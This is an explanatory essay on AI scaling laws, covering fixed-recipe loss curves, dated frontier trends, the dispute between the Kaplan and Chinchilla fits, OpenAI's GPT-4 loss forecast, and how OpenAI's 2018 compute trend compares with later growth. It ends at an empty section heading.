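# Scaling curves for one training recipe and dated trends of the AI frontier

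## Two kinds of curve and how they are related

Researchers who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use two kinds of chart. For the first, a developer trains the same sort of model several times at increasing scale, changes nothing else, and plots the results against scale. For the second, somebody plots the results of the world's best models against their release dates. Both charts tend to show smooth lines, and people use the word "scaling" in connection with both. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the word has referred at different times to bigger models, more data, more reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning. Researchers have clear laws only for how a model's error on one kind of text depends on the model's size and how much of that text it has trained on. Still, the second chart can be derived from the first with a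 few lines of algebra.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, the developer runs a huge amount of text and code through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). The result is a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes this process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki believes that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

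Since 2024 the most prominent of those techniques has been reasoning reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check and rewards correct answers, which teaches it to reason at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code in the reinforcement-learning stage.

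The usual measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, its error is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 1, the error is zero. The loss is the average of these errors over text that was not in the training data, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94, for instance, means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on any later reinforcement learning, because it is measured on the base model.

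Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and computing how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

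The training recipe is everything about the training except its scale: the architecture of the network, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the schedule, the mix of data and the sequence of training stages. A recipe is a set of rules, some of which change settings with scale. For example, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) needs to decay more slowly in longer runs.

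The composition of the training data is part of the recipe, while adding more data of the same composition is one of the ways to scale. A developer who changes the mix is therefore using a new recipe, even if the training code stays the same. Mathematics and AI research are rare in web text compared with gossip and forum posts, and a model must be very large before it learns such rare material. If the developer selects the data so that the wanted material is common, a far smaller model will learn it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives this as a main reason why tiny recent models outperform massive ones from a few years earlier.

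### The curve for one recipe

A fixed-recipe scaling curve is a fit through the results of several runs that share one recipe. Only the scale varies, and the horizontal axis shows it as compute, model size or quantity of data. With compute on that axis and pretraining loss on the vertical one, the fit usually has this form:

L = E + A·C^(-a)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible loss, the floor that L approaches as C grows. Language has such a floor because the earlier words in a text don't always determine the next one. The remaining term, A·C^(-a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

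The best-known numbers for such a law come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted the losses of over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their formula treats model size N (in parameters) and data D (in tokens) separately:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first number is the lowest loss possible, which "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" interprets as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. The second term is the penalty for a network of finite size, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or a loss of roughly 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible.

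Writing this formula in terms of compute alone requires finding the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for each compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this split by replacing D with C/(6N), differentiating the loss with respect to N, and setting the result to zero. With the exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, as C^(-αβ/(α+β)), which gives a = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154.

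An exponent this small means severely diminishing returns. To halve the reducible loss, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute, or 2^(1/0.154). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes a similar calculation for the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, where the loss falls as compute to the power -0.050 and the formula has no floor. Halving the loss then takes about a million times as much compute. The published charts look much more encouraging because both axes are logarithmic, which makes a power law appear as a straight line.

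The exponent also varies between studies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 for their own small models, compared with the 0.154 above. Their value is in line with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in another study, and they note that Hoffmann and colleagues used different data and split text into tokens differently. With an exponent of 0.093, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones.

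*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives a recent example of such a curve. It reports results for one recipe at roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. On private code, the loss was 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte (a unit that allows comparison between models with different tokens). Each model used at least ten times as much compute as the one before, but the loss fell by less each time. Even a small drop in loss may matter a great deal for what a model can do. After a short course of reinforcement learning, the second-largest model solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems and the largest solved 72%.

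### Adding the calendar

A dated frontier trend is a line through the best models' results, or through inputs such as training compute, plotted against calendar time. Only the measure has to stay the same from one point to the next. The budget, architecture, data, training stages and developer may all change. Pachocki published a chart of this kind in November 2026, plotting the pretraining loss of OpenAI's successive base models against date. Raschka welcomed it and wished for the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates.

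A scaling law such as L = E + A·C^(-a) contains no dates. A developer who repeats a 2022 training run in 2026 with the same recipe and compute should get the same loss. To turn the law into a forecast, one has to estimate separately how much compute developers will use each year, which depends on money, chips and electricity.

One also has to say how recipes will improve, and an improvement is usually expressed as a reduction in compute. If a new recipe reaches a given loss with a third of the compute an old one needs, its algorithmic efficiency relative to the old one is 3. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this efficiency gives its effective compute, the amount the old recipe would have needed for the same result. Magic, for example, reports that its own recipe is 48 times as efficient on private code as the one behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. The figure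 is 21 on mathematics papers and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems, so a single number for efficiency is an average over kinds of text.

Now let compute grow g-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency h-fold a year, both starting from year zero. After t years a frontier model has (g·h)^t times the effective compute of the first one. If R is the reducible loss in year zero, substituting effective compute for C in the scaling law gives

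L(t) = E + R·(g·h)^(-a·t)

The reducible loss changes by a factor of (g·h)^(-a) each year. The exponent a comes from experiments on one recipe, and g and h come from the history of the industry. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) built a statistical model on the same idea. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, multiplied model size and data by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, and fitted the result to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023.

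Some illustrative numbers make the relation easier to see. Take a = 0.154, g = 4 and h = 3, the last two being round estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Forethought quotes, and start with a reducible loss of 0.30. If developers froze their recipe and only compute grew, the reducible loss would fall by about 19% a year. With compute frozen and only the recipe improving, the fall would be 16%. With both growing, effective compute rises twelvefold a year and the fall is 32%. (The two separate falls do not add up to 35% because the remaining fractions multiply: 0.81 × 0.84 = 0.68.)

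| Year | Recipe frozen, compute ×4 a year | Compute frozen, efficiency ×3 a year | Both growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.095 |

In the last column, the loss drops by 0.095 in the first year, 0.065 in the second and 0.044 in the third. Both inputs grow as fast in the third year as in the first, but the yearly drop shrinks because each year removes the same share of the remaining loss above the floor. The drop looks even smaller on a chart of total loss, which includes the floor. With a floor of 1.69, the first year takes the total from 1.99 to about 1.90, a fall of less than 5%.

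The result is quite sensitive to the exponent. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093, the same twelvefold growth would cut the reducible loss by 21% a year instead of 32%.

### Where the formula can fail

The derivation assumes that every new recipe has the same exponent and floor as the old one, so each new recipe only shifts the curve along the compute axis. This is much the same as assuming that efficiency gains do not depend on scale. If recipes differ in their exponents, no single number h describes the step from one to the next.

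Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the number with a function of compute, f(C), the factor by which the new recipe reduces the compute C that the old one would need. Suppose the old recipe has exponent a, the new one has a larger exponent b, and both have the same floor. Setting the two reducible losses equal shows that f(C) grows as C^(1 - a/b). If a were 0.10 and b 0.12, every thousandfold increase in compute would roughly triple the new recipe's advantage. Such a scale-dependent improvement makes it harder to separate g from h, because part of what looks like the effect of better recipes in the dated trend comes from the growth of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found one when they compared the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a fairly high loss and 29 times less at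 a lower loss.

The historical record alone doesn't clearly show how much this matters for past trends. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model with exponents that differed or changed over time. These versions were slightly worse than the one with constant exponents at predicting models outside the fitted sample, but the researchers do not regard them as refuted. Training old and new recipes side by side at several scales seems a better way to settle the question.

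A third assumption is that no new stage of training appears. Reinforcement learning for reasoning breaks this assumption for any trend in abilities, because it can improve a model's answers without changing the loss of its base model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Among models with equally good base models, the score rose about 52% as fast as the trend for the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A formula that contains only pretraining compute and pretraining efficiency would therefore have missed much of the progress in these open reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% figure holds for the leading companies' closed models.

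### The frontier as an envelope

An envelope is a curve that runs along the edge of a family of curves, and scaling research already uses one within a single recipe. In one analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes, plotted each model's loss during training, and took the lowest loss that any of them reached at each level of compute. Small models did best at small budgets but fell behind larger ones as compute grew. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) also fits its law for compute only to the best runs at each scale. A fixed-recipe curve therefore consists of the best points from many runs, each of which flattens on its own.

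The dated frontier is built the same way, with recipes in place of model sizes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, assembled a small family of such curves. They chose one published model recipe and one public body of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with different amounts of compute. Each combination has its own curve, and a developer who always uses the best one available moves from curve to curve over the years. In the worked example, the year-three model has 64 times the compute of the first model and a recipe 27 times as efficient. The original recipe would have needed 1,728 times the original compute to match it. With 64 times the compute, the original recipe would have come down only to 0.158, compared with the frontier's 0.095, and its curve would have kept flattening.

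So the frontier can keep a steady slope even though each separate curve flattens. To lower the loss by another 0.095 in the second year of the example, developers would have to raise effective compute almost sixtyfold that year instead of twelvefold. They might manage it with a jump in spending, or with a recipe that has a larger exponent or a lower floor. Such changes can even steepen the line, as happened with OpenAI's published losses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these losses fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The slope alone does not show which of the possible causes was responsible.

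Different companies may also lead the frontier at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index by developer and finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends each sped up once. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A line through the best models overall follows first one company and then the other, so its bends need not reflect an industry-wide change.

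Replacing the dates with compute, as in the plot that Raschka would like to see, is not enough either. In the worked example, a line through the yearly frontier models against their actual compute would have an exponent of about 0.28, although every recipe in the example has an exponent of 0.154. The line is too steep because the models with more compute also have newer recipes. A developer who used it to predict the gain from a larger run of today's recipe would expect a fourfold increase in compute to remove 32% of the reducible loss, but it would remove only 19%.

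## Predicting GPT-4 from smaller runs of the same recipe

Developers predict the result of a large training run by training small models with the same recipe, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending it to the planned compute. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and published the outcome in March 2023. The method grew out of two earlier studies. In both, loss fell smoothly with scale, but their recommendations for allocating a compute budget were very different.

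### The fits of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained transformers on about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers varied the size of the model, the amount of data, the shape of the network and several other settings. Shape had little effect on loss, and a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Scale had a much larger effect. Loss fell as the number of parameters to the power -0.076, as the amount of data to the power -0.095, and as efficiently allocated compute to the power -0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%, provided that data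 and compute were plentiful.

To divide a budget between model size and data, they fitted curves to their models' losses throughout training and found the model size that gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute, C. The best size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the number of tokens. By this rule, a developer with a thousand times more compute should train a model about 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text. Training should also stop early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

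Over the following two years, developers built very large models but hardly increased the amount of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues then asked the same question about compute budgets using larger models, and analysed the results in three ways. From the envelope of their training curves, they found that the best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute. They also fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the minimum, which gave C^0.49. Finally, they fitted a formula for loss with separate terms for model size and data, which gave C^0.46. These exponents are all close to 0.5, so a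 developer with a thousand times more compute should increase both the model and the data roughly 32-fold.

Chinchilla tested this advice, using about the same training compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The fitted formula predicts a loss about 0.06 lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, because the penalty for finite data falls from 0.25 to 0.16 while the penalty for finite size rises only from 0.05 to 0.08. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

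Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to serve to customers.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Near the optimum, the loss hardly depends on how compute is split between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. With their exponent of 0.050, 20% more compute lowers the loss by less than 1%, or about 0.02 for their larger models. They estimated that repeating a run with a different random seed would change the loss by a similar amount. So a small systematic error in the measured losses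 can change the apparent best size a lot, even when the curve fits those losses very well.

Hoffmann and colleagues identified the learning rate as a likely source of such an error. Developers usually lower this rate gradually during training, and a model does best when the decline ends at about the same time as the training. In the 2020 study, the standard schedule ran for 131 billion tokens, and many of the losses were measured partway through. A model measured at 10 billion tokens was still training at a high learning rate, so its loss was worse than it would have been under a schedule designed for 10 billion.

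This made short training look less effective than it is. The bias is worst at small budgets, where it makes a tiny model trained for a long time look like the best choice. It fades as the budget grows and the runs get closer to their full length, so the best model size seems to rise faster than it does. Kaplan and colleagues had tried different schedules and found little effect on models trained to convergence, but they advised developers to stop training well before that point.

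The two studies also counted parameters differently. The 2020 study left out the embeddings because the results then fell on a cleaner line. This barely changes the count for a big network. One with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion parameters without the embeddings and 1.55 billion with them. But a network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has only 0.4 million without them and 6.8 million with them. The big network is therefore 3,750 times the size of the small one without embeddings, but only about 230 times with them. As a result, an exponent fitted over small models will come out higher if the count leaves out the embeddings. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those in the Chinchilla study had over 500 million.

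*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the disagreement to this way of counting parameters, together with the small scale of the early experiments. The AI researcher Weng (2026) revisits the question in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a review of the field. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a rather sensational Chinese news article from July 2026, Weng discusses parameter counting as the mainstream explanation in later research.

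A blog post by Diogo Almeida prompted the article in 新智元. Almeida worked on large models at OpenAI when the first scaling law came out, and he says the law was wrong because of a bug. The article's account of the fault starts with the fixed training length and the learning-rate schedule, so it overlaps heavily with the criticism from 2022. How much each cause contributed is still disputed.

The Chinchilla study also had a bug. A program fits the study's formula by adjusting five constants to make the errors as small as possible. According to 新智元, the program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructs part of the original data and disputes the published confidence intervals.

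Even the original paper contained a sign of trouble. Its fitted formula put the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion the team chose for Chinchilla. The broad advice has held up better than the fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* finds that the key results survive large perturbations, although systematic errors can change how the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with scale.

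An exponent thus depends on how the results were measured and fitted as well as on the recipe, and readers often can't tell which methods were used. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 describe the curve fitting, and only 19 provide the analysis code.

### The forecast for GPT-4

A developer planning a single run can avoid most of these disputes because it needs only a curve for its own recipe, measured the same way throughout, rather than an exponent that holds for every developer. Such a curve is useful because, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings. The company therefore put much of its effort into infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably across scales.

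To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methodology, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their final losses on its internal code, which was not in the training data, and fitted a power law with a floor. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it. This was a long extrapolation, since ten thousand times more compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor to about a quarter if the exponent were 0.154, as in the Chinchilla formula.

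Outsiders can't check the forecast very closely. OpenAI calls it highly accurate and shows the match in a chart, but gives no figure for the error. The chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the company kept the model's size, data and training compute secret. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word that the small runs shared the recipe. The test was still fair in one important respect, because OpenAI made the prediction before it knew the result.

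It also tried to predict an ability, using HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over the problems and reversed the sign, which gives a score of zero for a model that always succeeds and a higher score for one that often fails. In the smaller models this score fell approximately as a power of compute:

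-E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(-k)

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the score. A model with a score of 2 solves a typical problem in about 14% of its attempts. With ten times the compute, the score falls to 1 and the success rate rises to about 37%. Another tenfold increase lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the success rate to about 61%. A steady decline in the score therefore means a rapid rise in the success rate.

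The smaller models used for this forecast were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The published chart shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

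The successful forecasts covered little of what the finished model could do. OpenAI published no advance forecast for any exam, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 did much better than OpenAI's earlier models, which had become less accurate as they grew. Extending that trend would have led to the wrong prediction that GPT-4 would do even worse.

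### Why task success is harder to forecast

Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, so random variations tend to cancel out. It also falls with any improvement in those predictions, such as a rise in the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%. A coding problem, however, counts as solved only if the whole program works. In a simplified example, a program has 100 tokens, any wrong token breaks it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 97% of the time will write the program correctly in about 5% of its attempts. At 99% per token, it will succeed in about 37%. A developer with only small models may see no successes and so have no data to fit a curve to. OpenAI therefore restricted its analysis to problems that every model had solved at least once.

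Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this difficulty to the probability that a model puts on the wrong options. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, it will choose correctly when the wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not when one of them has 0.4. Predicting the score therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of these particular wrong answers change with scale. The loss, by contrast, depends only on the probability of the text that actually comes next.

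Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, which does not reveal the particular technologies behind it.

### Beyond the fitted runs

Developers still use small runs to reduce the risk of expensive ones. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) describe this as a main use of scaling laws, but also point to gaps between scaling studies and practice.

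Magic's four losses on private code allow a rough check on a recent recipe. If each step in compute was exactly tenfold, a power law with a floor, fitted exactly through the first three losses, predicts 0.185 for the fourth. The actual loss was 0.194, so the prediction was off by less than 5%. But the predicted improvement over the third model was 0.017, about twice the actual 0.008, and this error matters more when deciding whether a bigger run is worth the money. The compute figures are rounded and three points are the minimum for a curve with three constants, so a developer with more runs could probably do better.

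Small runs may also not show that the curve will change at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* cites 2022 work by Caballero and colleagues, who found that breaks in scaling trends are hard to predict from smaller-scale data.

If the recipe changes, the old fit may be of little use. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, note that researchers calibrated the laws behind modern training for a single situation, in which text is plentiful and the model sees each piece once. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, instead assume a fixed stock of text, train on it repeatedly, and combine several models into an ensemble. With 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives at most 250 billion parameters, however much compute is available. The law in the second paper gives about 7,000 times as many parameters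 at 10^29 FLOP, though this number is highly speculative because that budget is some 170,000 times Chinchilla's. The two rules differ this much because they describe different recipes, and researchers could not have found the second rule by doing more Chinchilla-style runs.

The fits don't predict dates either. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other, because the compute law predicted lower losses than the slowly growing supply of training text could support. They put the crossing point at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. By early 2022, DeepMind had trained Gopher with two-thirds of that compute.

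A pretraining curve also doesn't cover later stages of training. In 2023 this mattered fairly little for exam results. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model and the version trained further on human feedback did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. The omission became much more serious later, with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

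## OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute and what became of it

OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI and compute* plotted the compute used in prominent training runs against their dates and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Growth slowed at about the time the post appeared, although some people expected the trend to continue for years.

### Fifteen training runs

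The chart began with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Systems for recognising speech, translating text and playing video games came in between. The fifteen runs did not share a training recipe, and many were for different tasks. OpenAI picked them because they were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate their compute.

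OpenAI counted the operations from the design of the network where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their full speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.) AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, over 300,000 times as much, or 18 doublings in five years. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase.

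The trend line followed the projects that used the most compute, and important advances could fall far below it. An appendix to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of OpenAI's post, lists some results that needed little compute. One is the original 2017 transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, about 1/20,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, since the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But it also wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, that physics would limit their efficiency, and that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth would continue. When it later added systems going back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012, so the growth rate had already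 changed sharply once.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was less careful when he testified to Congress in June 2018. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he cited the 300,000-fold increase and added, "We expect this trend to continue." He also made a weaker prediction, which came true, that compute would increase substantially every year for at least five years.

### Where the line would have led

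Let C₀ be AlphaGo Zero's compute, 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and let t be the number of months since October 2017. Continuing the trend then gives

C(t) = C₀·2^(t/3.4)

If the trend had continued, compute would have doubled 24.7 more times by October 2024, and the largest run would have used 4.4 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that no model passed 10^26 FLOP until xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of more than 40,000. The table compares the trend with some of the largest runs since 2018, also using Epoch AI's estimates.

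| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | FLOP on the 2018 line | Line divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 | 300 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 | 4,600 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^29 | 11,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^31 | 55,000 |

Within two months, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would soon become too expensive to sustain. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and assumed that compute would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six. Even if special hardware made compute another thousand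 times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four years longer. On the same assumptions, a training run on the trend line in October 2024 would have cost between $1 trillion and $16 trillion.

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise. Its report *AI and Compute* calculated that the cost of a single model would pass US GDP in June 2026 if compute got no cheaper, and in May 2027 if its price halved every two years. Costs grow so fast on this trend that the falling price delays the date by only 11 months.

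CSET also said that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. This was premature. CSET had estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 used about half that amount the following year, and Grok 4 later used nearly thirteen times the estimate. The 2018 trend was too expensive to sustain, but training compute still grew very quickly.

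The difference shifts forecast dates by years. Using a mid-range estimate of the brain's complexity, Carey calculated that simulating a human brain for eighteen years would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the trend would reach that amount within three and a half years, by early 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in mid-2025.

### The slower line since 2018

The last points on OpenAI's chart made the line steeper. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI treats AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Even without them, Epoch AI finds that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018, to a factor of about 4.2 a year (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9).

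Growth in training compute may have slowed because early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, which left room for rapid growth at first. Until 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips, and by 2016 the large projects were using 10 to 100. Runs above roughly 10^22 FLOP then required big dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build. If this is right, part of the growth before 2018 was a one-time catch-up. Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation, and the estimated date of the slowdown depends on the method used.

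Epoch AI puts recent growth in training compute at four to five times a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to March 2023 at those rates gives 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that contains the estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI's 2018 rate would have given about 3 × 10^26. This is an easy test of Epoch AI's rates, however, because they were fitted to data that include GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI gets 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 for the frontier. With those rates, a forecaster in 2020 would have predicted roughly 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which contains the GPT-4 estimate but spans almost a factor of ten.

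### Price, duration and budget

The compute of a training run is a product of three terms:

C = (dollars spent per day) × (operations per dollar) × (days of training)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

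The cost figure includes the effect of longer runs, because developers pay for chips for as long as they train. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, which leaves 2.5-fold growth in spending per day. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper compute accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a fifth, and higher daily spending for more than half. These shares are rough because the figures cover different periods. In a separate breakdown of growth since 2018, Epoch AI attributed 1.69-fold a year to more chips, 1.53-fold to longer training and 1.41-fold to faster chips.

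According to Quartz (2026), Brockman testified in court that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, compared with about $30 million in 2017. That is average growth of 2.3 times a year over nine years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing capacity grew faster than power, about 17-fold over the two years, because newer chips do more with each watt. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the company's spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, at fourfold a year.

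A company's total compute can grow without its largest training run growing at the same rate. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and developers also use a great deal for experiments with new recipes. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one Microsoft site could perform about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's took. Together those runs would use 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times Grok 4's total, so the hardware for a much larger run existed by December 2025. It is hard to know whether anyone has used it for one, because companies reveal little about their newest models. Grok 4 is the largest run in Epoch AI's published summary, but the growth rate of five times a year is least certain for the most recent period.

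### What could slow it

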